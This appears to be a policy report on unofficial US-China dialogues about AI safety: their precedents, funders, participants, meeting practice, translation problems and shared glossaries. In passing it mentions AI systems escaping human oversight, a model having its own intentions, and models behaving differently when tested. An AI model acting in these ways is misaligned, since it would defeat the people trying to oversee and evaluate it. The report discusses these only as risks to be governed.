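In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy this recombinant DNA in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the hazards. No law required this, but researchers generally complied.

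About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. More than a dozen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists recommended resuming most experiments, with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, above all weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists wanted to put off the most dangerous work, such as copying genes from highly infectious organisms.

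The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, based its June 1976 guidelines on the recommendations. Laboratories that ignored the guidelines could lose their grants. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

Asilomar has a far clearer record of influence than Pugwash. The scientists who proposed the precautions would themselves have to follow them, and one agency could enforce them through its funding. But the organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Critics objected that scientists were judging the risks of work they stood to benefit from. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily.

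### Nuclear weapons, genetics and AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners** | Governments | Mostly universities and public institutes | Mostly private companies |
| **Visibility of violations** | High for tests in the air and large radars, low for small underground tests | Low outside the laboratory | High for large data centres, low for the work inside them |
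| **Pace of change** | Years for a new weapon system | Months for a new technique | Months for a new model |
| **Commercial stakes** | Military contracts | Small, but about to grow | Very large |
| **Experts' role** | Mostly advice | Their own experiments | Advice from some, development by others |

Who owns a technology determines whom the participants have to convince. In the ABM case, a handful of Soviet leaders could decide for the whole country. At Asilomar, the scientists had to convince one another and the NIH. Frontier AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a government cannot control them by threatening to withdraw grants. It would have to persuade them, pass a law, or restrict something they need, such as chips.

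The ABM Treaty was fairly easy to check because a nationwide defence needs huge radars that take years to build. American satellites spotted a forbidden one near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. Biology is a much less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Western governments began to grasp its scale only after a defection in 1989. AI lies between the two, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what model is training there or whether the developer has tested it properly.

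Speed is a problem for anyone hoping to repeat the success of the ABM Treaty. Eight years passed between the Udaipur conference and the treaty, and less than two between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines. Even in the shorter period, AI developers can replace their models several times. An agreement on the details of one model would probably be out of date before it took effect, so a slow dialogue would do better to work on questions that outlast particular models, such as how to check a developer's claims.

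Scientists paused recombinant DNA research before there was much money in it. Genentech, the field's first big company, was founded in 1976. AI developers already have investors, customers and rivals, and they would lose far more from a pause than Berg did.

Pugwash also met a need that is now smaller. In 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. Evangelista, writing about nuclear talks, observes that Americans and Chinese have much more contact than Americans and Soviets did, so meetings between scientists are less special. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had. Without that access, a dialogue could not influence Beijing through its scientists, as Pugwash may have influenced Moscow.

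Gardels sees a split between the scientists who founded modern AI, some of whom fear it most, and the people who now develop it for profit. He hopes the founders' moral weight can restrain the companies. Pugwash supports this hope only modestly, because the Soviet scientists' prestige seems to have mattered mainly when they could reach a leader who was already inclined to agree. Researchers inside the companies seem more like the scientists at Asilomar, since they do the work themselves. But Berg could postpone his own experiment, whereas a company can give a researcher's work to somebody else if the researcher stops.

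## Who convenes the dialogues and who takes part

Concordia AI maintains a database of unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. It seems to be the fullest public count, though Concordia AI is not a detached observer, because it also hosts an AI safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) reported eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues focused on AI since 2022, only two of which dealt mainly with frontier AI safety and governance.

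Concordia's definition of frontier AI covered the most capable general-purpose models and specialised systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excluded autonomous weapons, so a dialogue on AI in warfare could count among the eight AI dialogues but not among the two on frontier AI. Concordia also counted at least 40 unofficial dialogues between the United States and China on all subjects. Even if all eight AI dialogues had been between those two countries, they would have been at most a fifth of that total.

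The more recent figure of twelve comes from Kimmel, who attributes it to Concordia without giving a period or a definition. Kimmel was writing in September 2026, two months after Concordia released a new edition of its report, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The twelve may be all the dialogues on AI, up from eight, or only those on AI safety, up from two. Kimmel also calls them "Track IIs", whereas the eight included Track 1.5. The two counts are therefore not comparable and can't show how fast the field is growing. It probably is growing, since *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) noted an increase in Track II dialogues, and several series began in 2024.

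The table covers five dialogue series about which the organisers have disclosed a fair amount. CISS is the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| Convenor | Partner | Timing | Subject | Participants | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum (International Dialogues on AI Safety) | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, for the 2025 meeting | Since 2023 | Extreme risks from AI | Mostly senior scientists | Joint statements |
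| Brookings Institution | CISS | Since 2019 | AI in national security | Former officials, security and technology experts | Glossary, commentaries |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | CISS | Four meetings, 2024–25 | Military AI and escalation | Think tanks, universities, companies, international organisations | Summary |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | China-U.S. Green Fund | Eighth round in 2025 | Digital economy | Former officials, academics, think tanks, industry | Consensus agreement with participants' names |
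| AI Safety Connect | Meets alongside AI summits and the UN General Assembly | Twice a year | AI safety coordination | Policymakers, companies, academics | Public panels |

Other dialogues are harder to classify. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs talks on economics that include AI. Whether to count these, or the National Committee's talks on the digital economy, is a matter of judgement. Globethics, an ethics organisation, held an AI Safety Dialogue at its 2025 forum and published the proceedings as *Harnessing the power of AI* (2026).

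### What a convenor needs

A convenor needs contacts on both sides, or a partner that has them. The National Committee has worked on exchanges with China since 1972, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, has worked there since 2008. The Safe AI Forum had no such history and relied on the standing of the scientists who joined it. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, recounts that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first of the scientists' meetings, at Ditchley Park in England in 2023, and later founded the Forum. FAR.AI housed the Forum until late 2024.

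Heide also co-wrote the guidance on AI dialogues by Guest and colleagues, so the best-known dialogue among scientists and some of the most detailed advice on running one come partly from the same person. This may help explain why the two are so similar, and it means the dialogue's design is not independent evidence for the advice.

A partner institution in the other country knows whom to invite and whether they are free to come. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* records that the Safe AI Forum worked with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute for its 2025 meeting in Shanghai. The institute's dean, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had signed the statements from all three earlier meetings. A convenor that depends on a partner also lets that partner influence which views the visitors hear. Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue both work with CISS, so Americans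 and Europeans may be hearing from overlapping groups of Chinese experts.

Governments do not take part in Track II dialogues, but Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told KPBS that the dialogues need some support from both governments to work. He said they can gain time but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), thinks official talks matter partly because they are a "green light from the top in China". Unofficial talks could benefit from the same signal. Sarah Beran, the National Committee's incoming president, planned to use whatever the two presidents said about AI in September as an opening for the committee's next meeting.

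### Who pays

Guest and colleagues recommend that dialogues take money from foundations that have neither strong ties to a political party nor a reputation for being hawkish or dovish towards a participating country. They cite Pugwash, whose reliance on funding from Cyrus Eaton damaged its credibility in the United States. Few AI dialogues publish their accounts, but some of their funders are publicly known.

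The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings dialogue with CISS, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The Berggruen Institute also owns the Venice building where the scientists held their third meeting. It publishes *Noema*, where Gardels compared those meetings to Pugwash, so the comparison appeared in a magazine with ties to the meetings.

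Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum's AI policy work, which includes more than the dialogues. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

These foundations are all Western, though they are not parties to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing as a government or an AI company would be. Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It has also given $2.5 million to GovAI, the research organisation where Kimmel studied official AI talks and where Heide worked in 2023. A sceptic could reasonably object that the same funder supports people who hold dialogues and people who write about them. Shared funding does not make their technical claims wrong, but it is a reason to want assessments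 from people outside the field. The disclosures leave out what Chinese partners contribute, so they do not show whether both sides share the cost.

### Scientists

AI scientists can explain how people might lose control of a system and judge whether a proposed safeguard would work. The famous ones also attract attention. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories of the scientists' statements. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

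Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both countries, the people who know most about testing advanced models often have no political or regulatory authority, while those with authority often cannot evaluate the models. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make the limits of each participant's influence clear to everyone. Otherwise, participants may feel deceived when another participant's institution does the opposite of what that person said in the meeting.

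### Former officials and military officers

Former officials know how ministries make decisions and which objections will stop an idea. Kimmel's survey shows how much this experience can affect expectations. Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue: people who had taken part in official US-Chinese dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and people currently involved in Track II work on AI safety. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the participants in official dialogues thought only two topics had a better than even chance of productive talks, while the Track II group was more optimistic about nearly all twelve.

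Track II participants may know more about where technical cooperation is possible. But people who think cooperation is hopeless are unlikely to spend their time on these meetings, so optimists are probably overrepresented. A dialogue made up only of optimists could produce proposals that no government would accept. Including a few negotiators disappointed by past negotiations would be an easy way to identify those proposals.

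Former officials can lose their access when another party takes office. On Brookings' podcast, Edelman doubts that a Track II group can ever claim more access than official diplomats have, but hopes it has better ideas.

Retired officers can explain how commanders use a system under pressure, which scientists may never have seen. They can also say which limits a military would accept. They cannot discuss classified plans or capabilities, and serving officers are even more constrained. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, has noticed that Chinese participants increasingly admit to being behind in some areas of AI but want to talk anyway. Chinese officers would find this hard to admit in official talks.

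Guest and colleagues suggest that dialogues on AI accidents avoid dwelling on military uses, because discussing them encourages participants to think about winning. This is a good reason to keep some scientists' meetings separate from security dialogues. The disadvantage is that a military accident could also be catastrophic, and the military experts best able to prevent one would be absent from the scientists' meetings.

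### Serving diplomats and civil society

Serving diplomats face the conflict Kelman described between influence and freedom to explore ideas. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends inviting people from defence, foreign policy and governance institutions as observers. Observers could listen without having to defend a policy, but other participants might speak less freely with officials in the room.

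The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing in August 2026, and its subjects included AI. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) mentions Chinese government agencies and local authorities but names only the Asia Society, a nonprofit, on the American side. It is also hard to know which American official to invite. The Asia Society lists at least nine parts of the US government with some role in frontier AI, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of talks with other countries about reducing risk.

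Civil society groups bring the concerns of people who neither build AI nor regulate it, and they can ask questions that governments and companies would rather avoid. But these groups have little to offer in return for a concession, and no single group can speak for the public. International organisations can also widen a discussion, as in the China-Europe meetings, where they took part alongside companies and universities.

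### Whether security experts still dominate

In May 2024, Concordia found that most participants in AI dialogues were foreign policy and military experts. There were fewer academic scientists, company representatives, and specialists in related dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Who attends a meeting affects what it can achieve. For example, security experts may agree that people should remain in control of a weapon but be unable to say how to verify that they do.

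The dialogues have since expanded to include biosecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative launched a forum on AI and biology in April 2024, and a nonprofit called INHR added biology to its existing series on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, describes these as the first discussions between China and the West about how AI could affect biological security.

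But it gave no new breakdown of participants by profession. A few new dialogues with biologists do not show that security experts have lost their majority, because existing dialogues may have grown too. Some recent contacts still rely heavily on people from national security. In *Ahead of Beijing (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026)*, three Americans describe their six-day visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. One had served on the National Security Council staff, another had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, and the third, a researcher on China, had worked at OpenAI. They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives.

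### Companies

People who work at AI companies know which safeguards are in use, what they cost and how often they fail. Several Chinese company representatives attended the scientists' meeting in Beijing in March 2024, and Guest and Williams note that some signed its statement. Other participants, such as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, have left the industry. Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge of the most advanced models goes out of date within months.

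Western frontier companies are easier to find at open events. AI Safety Connect brings policymakers, companies and academics together twice a year, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Its 2026 meeting in New Delhi included panelists from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon Web Services and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi*. Speaking on a public panel is much less risky for a company than letting a researcher talk privately with rivals for three days, and it is also less likely to reveal anything the company has not already published.

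Companies have reason to worry about private talks. Guest and Williams warn that participants could spread knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. Safety and capability research are hard to separate, because explaining why a safeguard works may require explaining how the model works. Guest and colleagues suggest banning technical specifics, choosing participants who will obey the ban, and limiting discussion to conceptual questions. These measures lower the risk, but they may also exclude the details needed for a useful agreement.

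Political disputes make attendance even harder. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's output. The Straits Times reports that China called the accusation groundless. An American company that believes the accusation would need a strong reason to send its researchers to a private meeting with staff from those firms.

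Lack of concern in China is not the only obstacle. Guest and Williams knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk from Chinese company leaders than from American ones, but Concordia's review of 2024 includes several. At a conference in Beijing that June, the chief executive of Baichuan Intelligence compared advanced AI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs. The chief executive of Moonshot AI raised the possibility that a model could have its own intentions. Such people might be receptive participants if their companies and governments let them attend.

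Official talks do not make up for the companies' absence. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the weaknesses of the official US-Chinese channel. Governments could therefore agree on what companies should report after an accident without consulting them.

### How close Chinese participants are to their government

Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans, and more evidence now supports this. CISS does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three influential people in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese AI safety work abroad. They are Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

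Critics object that such participants are really messengers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risk but argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies. If so, an American who thinks a Chinese colleague has been persuaded may only have heard what Beijing was already willing to say. The Chinese participant, meanwhile, may be learning what independent Americans actually think, in which case the Chinese side would get more information than it gives.

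A participant who delivers a government's message can also take ideas back to that government. An adviser to China's State Council can take a proposal to people with power much more easily than an American professor can reach the White House. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences had a similar advantage. Even a participant who never departs from the official line can explain which parts of it are fixed and which are open to discussion.

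Outsiders can't easily tell which description fits. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* mentions that Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for a revival of official talks. The two presidents announced a dialogue in May. Fu and Zhao may have helped persuade Beijing, or they may have been preparing foreigners for a decision it had already made. Better evidence of influence would be a Chinese participant taking a position the government opposed at the time and later adopted.

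American participants can have national loyalties too. Kelly and colleagues stress that they did not represent their government, but they also write that they "made the American case". The larger difference may be whether participants can reach their governments after they return home. If the Chinese can reach their leaders while the Americans face an uninterested administration, a dialogue could inform Beijing but change little in Washington. Choosing more independent Chinese participants would not solve that problem, because the American side would need people its own government listens to.

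### Choosing participants

Guest and colleagues took their selection criteria mostly from manuals on Track II diplomacy. Participants should understand how hard the problem is, want to solve it, follow the rules and be willing to look beyond official positions. They should also get on well with others, have a reputation for honesty and know people in the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. Kelman found that good connections and freedom from official positions are difficult to combine.

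The guidance also recommends participants with a range of views about the other country. Hawks may make the meeting less pleasant, but if one comes home in favour of a proposal, other hawks are more likely to believe them. The evidence for these criteria is modest, because the manuals deal mainly with violent conflicts, and Guest and colleagues acknowledge their limited experience with AI safety dialogues.

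Organisers who hold several meetings must also decide how many people to replace each time. Suppose ten Americans and ten Chinese attend each of three meetings. If the same people come every time, there are 100 cross-national pairs, and each pair meets three times. If half of each delegation is new at the second and third meetings, there are 250 pairs, but the average pair meets only 1.2 times. The larger network gives more people someone to call, but a call about a suspected AI attack requires considerable trust, which one meeting may not build. Guest and colleagues think the right balance varies from case to case.

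Some people have taken part in several of the scientists' meetings. Yao signed the first three statements, while Hinton signed the second and third and attended the Shanghai meeting in 2025. Returning participants remember what the other side said before and can notice when its position changes, though they may also get used to disagreements that a newcomer would question.

### Participants from third countries

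A US-Chinese dialogue can include people from other countries. They bring expertise from outside the two powers and may make the discussion feel less like a contest. Their presence can also protect American participants from accusations of dealing privately with an adversary. Other governments may be more willing to accept ideas that their own experts helped develop.

Adding nationalities can make agreement harder, and neutral experts are difficult to find. In the figures Guest and colleagues used, the ten countries that produced the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear American allies. An organiser who chooses researchers on expertise alone may end up with a meeting that looks biased against China. Inviting people from neutral or China-aligned countries would correct the balance but might reduce the group's expertise.

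The scientists' dialogues rely heavily on Bengio and Hinton, who both hold positions at universities in Canada, a US ally. Their scientific reputations may matter more to Chinese colleagues than Canada's alliances do. Reputation would be less likely to outweigh alliances in a dialogue on military AI, where a participant's nationality is a better guide to whose weapons they are likely to worry about.

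## How a meeting is run

Organisers disclose much less about what happens inside a closed meeting than about its results. Describing a meeting from invitation to readout therefore requires combining the few public records of AI dialogues with advice from Track II work on other subjects. The 2023 report by Guest and colleagues has the most detailed advice, written for meetings where mostly technical experts, including Americans and Chinese, discuss how advanced AI might escape human control.

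### Where the advice comes from

Guest and colleagues studied three cases: Pugwash, Asilomar, and a series of AI ethics workshops that has brought together people from Eastern and Western countries since 2019. They also drew on two handbooks by Track II practitioners, one by Peter Jones and one by Heidi and Guy Burgess, and on their own experience in AI governance.

This is fairly weak evidence. The search for cases was not systematic, and only Pugwash closely resembles a dialogue between rivals about a dangerous technology. Just five of the 139 people the authors counted at Asilomar came from Soviet institutions, and the ethics workshops did not focus on catastrophic risk. The handbooks' focus on violent conflict and the authors' limited experience with AI safety dialogues weaken the evidence further. Pugwash and Asilomar are also famous partly because people think they succeeded. Failed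 meetings may have followed the same practices, so it is hard to tell which practices helped without studying some failures. The authors accept that organisers may need to depart from the advice where its reasoning does not apply.

### Before the meeting

A convenor may visit experts long before they meet as a group. In March 2026 Fynn Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Tsinghua University, where it met Andrew Yao. Yao later attended the forum's three-day meeting in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The university describes the visit only as an academic exchange, but it was an obvious chance to find out what people were willing to discuss.

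Preparatory papers are better known from older dialogues. Pugwash scientists presented papers, and Kelman prepared participants by meeting each side separately. Guest and colleagues do not discuss such papers. The nearest equivalent in an AI dialogue comes from the ninth meeting between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS, held in Munich in February 2024. According to Brookings, the two teams compared their government agencies' published definitions of six military terms, so someone must have collected those definitions beforehand.

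Guest and colleagues recommend a comfortable venue that everyone can reach and neither side symbolically controls. They suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both the United States and China. This advice comes from Jones, and some AI dialogues follow it. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams meet in third countries, and met online during the pandemic (Brookings, 2025). Another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in May 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024).

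Other organisers hold meetings in one side's country. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a four-day meeting in Beijing and lists eight Americans and at least twice as many Chinese. Meeting in one side's country lets more local experts attend, but they may outnumber the visitors. Visas can also be an obstacle, and the agreement asks the United States to consider making it easier for Chinese AI and semiconductor scholars to get them for conferences.

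### In the room

Organisers need to settle the rules before anyone says anything sensitive. The National Committee's discussions were off the record. Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop on AI testing in Singapore in December 2024 under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what. Guest and colleagues also want the facilitator to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves.

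They advise participants to treat the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation, so that admitting a weakness in their own side's position helps everyone understand the problem instead of giving something away. The facilitator can encourage this by asking which safety goals the participants share and asking them to set aside wider disputes between their countries. The authors call setting these disputes aside a difficult trade-off because they matter. A Chinese participant who thinks American chip controls are the main obstacle to cooperation may not want to leave them out.

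Technical sessions may make joint inquiry easier, because technical questions often have clearer right answers than political ones. Paul Berg, who organised the Asilomar conference, thought the scientists there stayed more engaged because they discussed how to make organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. Historians have found, however, that scientists at Pugwash could not put aside their national loyalties, even temporarily. Its organisers believed they could, and this belief helped to maintain goodwill when relations were bad.

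The Singapore workshop is one of the few whose organisers published the order of events. More than 20 researchers and other specialists from over six countries first heard presentations on how different jurisdictions test AI. They then split into small groups to discuss how to identify, measure and reduce risks, and how to watch for new ones.

Small groups give each person much more time to speak. If everyone shares a three-hour session equally, each person gets nine minutes in a plenary of 20 and 36 minutes in a group of five. Guest and colleagues recommend small groups especially when the whole meeting is deadlocked, because organisers can choose people with the right expertise or a shared background. Jones gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose experience of the same work could give them a basis for trust that the larger delegations lack. The small group still has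 to persuade the other participants afterwards.

The recommendation to include shared meals and excursions comes from Jones and from Pugwash, which had a busy social programme. AI dialogues disclose little about the social side of their meetings. Two American scientists thought informal conversations at Pugwash had changed Mikhail Millionshchikov's mind about missile defence, which is a good reason to leave some of the timetable free of formal sessions.

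### What a facilitator contributes

Jones, building on work by Kelman and Cohen, describes three kinds of input from a facilitator, which Guest and colleagues adapt to AI. One is a theoretical input, which introduces a concept or research finding that some participants may not know, such as an experiment on whether a model behaves differently during a test. Another is a content observation, which is a comment on what people are saying, such as that two participants are using the same word for different risks.

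A process observation is a comment on how the discussion itself is going. Jones once facilitated a meeting at which each side saw its own politics as complex and messy and the other side's as orderly. Each therefore thought the other had to act first, and neither would. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing out that both sides held the same belief about each other. The same thing could easily happen in a dialogue on AI. An American who knows how many agencies in Washington have a say in AI policy may still imagine a single plan in Beijing, and a Chinese participant may make the same mistake about Washington.

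Facilitators can also influence the outcome by choosing which findings to present. Jones advises them to be impartial but not neutral, meaning they should treat participants fairly but may express a strong view. Guest and colleagues add that they should be open about why they took the job. Someone who took it out of fear of an AI catastrophe should say so at the beginning, because participants who found out later might suspect the agenda had been a trick.

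### One Chinese word for safety and security

Many Chinese AI experts speak good English, but a dialogue can still go wrong over basic vocabulary. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so 人工智能安全 can mean either AI safety or AI security. *The State of AI Safety in China* explains that in English, AI safety is about preventing AI from causing broad harm through accidents or misuse, while AI security is about protecting AI systems from attack, for instance by preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Where the Chinese is ambiguous, Concordia translates it as "AI safety/security".

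The ambiguity can make two sides seem to agree when they do not. If an American proposes cooperation on AI safety, meaning tests for loss of control, a Chinese participant could accept and then prepare for talks about data protection. Outsiders can also misjudge how much work China is doing on catastrophic risk. In 2024 Concordia found that several influential Chinese industry associations had set up projects or committees on 人工智能安全. These groups were working mainly on content and data security, but an American might have taken them as a sign of widespread concern about frontier AI.

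Zhao's (2026) *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") shows how the word can mislead engineers too. Suppose the developers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker might still get past the check on software updates and install an update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call this only an 安全 problem, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask how the developers keep attackers out. Zhao therefore wants Chinese engineers to keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 (*anbao*), a word associated with guarding and protection, for security.

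This would help in a glossary or a technical paper, but Chinese laws and standards already use 安全 for both, and Zhao does not propose renaming them. A delegate quoting official policy would still use 安全.

English usage is not consistent either. Participants in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dialogue noted that Americans tend to use "AI security" to refer to weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control, much of which Concordia would call safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Interpreters can't resolve this through word choice alone, so it is safer to ask the speaker which harm they want to prevent, and who or what would cause it.

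Guest and colleagues suggest choosing participants who speak fluent English, hiring interpreters who understand machine learning, or compiling a glossary. Selecting for fluent English excludes some good candidates. If an interpreter repeats every remark after the speaker has finished, a participant with nine minutes of a plenary session can speak for only about four and a half.

### What the glossaries have done

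The Brookings and Tsinghua teams realised early that they lacked common definitions. Each team writes its own glossary, and the two compare definitions without trying to agree on a single wording, although China Daily calls the result a shared glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told the newspaper that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently".

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) at first contained mostly military terms and grew slowly. At the twelfth meeting, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 AI risk terms, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team added nine terms to its glossary in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

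The definitions of loss of control show why the work was worthwhile. The Americans define it as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military law scholar Li Qiang found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed a broader one. It covers systems that people cannot effectively oversee, systems that do not operate as people intended, and a failure to control knowledge about weapons.

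| Situation | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| People can no longer oversee a system | Yes | Yes |
| A system pursues the wrong goal, but people can still stop it | No | Yes |
| Terrorists use a model to learn how to make a biological weapon | No | Yes |

Americans would normally call the third situation misuse. So if both governments promised to prevent loss of control, China could expect restrictions on model outputs, while the United States might be thinking only of systems that escape oversight.

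Li also borrows two tests from international law on when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps organise or plan its military actions, but "effective control" over a particular act requires proof that the state ordered that act. By analogy, someone who gives an AI agent a general task might have overall control of it without effective control of each step it takes.

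A written definition can also show how strict a term is. In the American glossary, "catastrophic risk" covers only events that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a country's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An engineered disease that killed a tenth of the population and did no other damage would not qualify, though many people worried about catastrophic AI risk would surely want to include it.

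The glossaries have exposed such differences, but neither binds a government. Guest and colleagues hoped that writing them would improve cooperation, and cited a nuclear security glossary that seemed to help Americans and Chinese work together. The AI glossaries are too recent, and too closely tied to one dialogue, to confirm that writing them has this effect.

### Drafting and follow-up

Organisers who want a readout can limit bargaining over its wording by not asking anyone to sign it. The Singapore readout included some shared views but said that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. Such a text can record disagreements, but it carries less weight because no named person has endorsed it.

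The scientists in London drafted and signed a joint statement during their three-day meeting. The National Committee's delegations also produced an agreement, in which each side admitted something awkward. The Americans acknowledged that Chinese controls on rare earths hurt the US semiconductor and defence industries, and the Chinese acknowledged that these controls could reduce China's market share. Such admissions are more informative than a general call for cooperation. Guest and colleagues advise organisers who bring their own proposals to let participants change them substantially, so that the results belong to the group.

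They expect most of the influence to come afterwards, when participants talk privately to their own institutions. These conversations are hard to trace, but there is good evidence that some groups keep working together. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records 14 rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue since October 2019, about two a year, and three research reports on terminology from each side. The National Committee's group started its 2025 meeting by reviewing what both governments had done in the previous year, which is a simple way to check whether earlier ideas still make sense.

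### What confidentiality costs

The full Chatham House Rule hides who attended as well as who spoke. Guest and colleagues recommend protecting speakers' identities and deciding separately whether to disclose the attendance list. Anonymity lets participants question their own government's policy without being named in the press. It can also help a good proposal, because people who dislike its author may consider it on its merits.

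Because the meetings are confidential, outsiders cannot hold a speaker to a promise, and experts who were not there cannot correct a technical mistake. Most information about a meeting's success also comes from organisers and participants, who have an interest in making it look worthwhile. Brookings reports that its dialogue with Tsinghua dispelled myths about how each side uses AI in national security. This may well be true, but readers cannot check which myths the participants believed or whether they changed their minds.

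Anonymity also protects participants less from their own governments than from the public. Guest and colleagues think organisers neither could nor should hide participants' names from governments, and another member of the delegation may report what a participant said. A Chinese expert who fears a ministry more than the press may therefore stay guarded whatever confidentiality rule the meeting uses.

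Keeping the attendance list secret makes it easier to invite people who would risk a political backlash if they were known to attend, and prevents one controversial guest from discrediting the meeting. But a summary from unnamed experts is easy to ignore. Concordia's summary of the Singapore workshop gives the approximate number of participants and countries but no names, so readers cannot judge how influential the group was or whose interests it represented.

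The National Committee took the opposite approach and published the names and affiliations of both delegations. The list shows that the American side included people from business and industry as well as academics. But a full list can make it easier to guess who said something, especially if only one participant works in the relevant field.

Guest and colleagues propose naming only the people who would gain more than they lose from publicity, and stating that others attended. This seems a sensible compromise for most AI dialogues, but it could mislead if organisers named the independent scientists and left out the company staff. Organisers could reduce that problem by publishing how many participants came from companies, universities and government-linked institutes. A list of signatories, such as the one from London, may also be an incomplete record of attendance, since it leaves out anyone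 who attended but refused to sign.

Berg, by contrast, thought that inviting journalists to Asilomar had protected the conference from looking like a secretive group of scientists imposing its conclusions on everyone else. Guest and colleagues think that letting people speak freely matters more in most AI dialogues, but they recommend considering Berg's approach when a meeting needs broad public legitimacy.

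## What is put on the agenda

Convenors need to choose subjects carefully because confidentiality protects the person who speaks but not a company or government whose secrets that person gives away. They generally look for a danger that both countries want to avoid and that experts could make progress on without helping a rival build stronger systems. It also helps if governments could act on the result.

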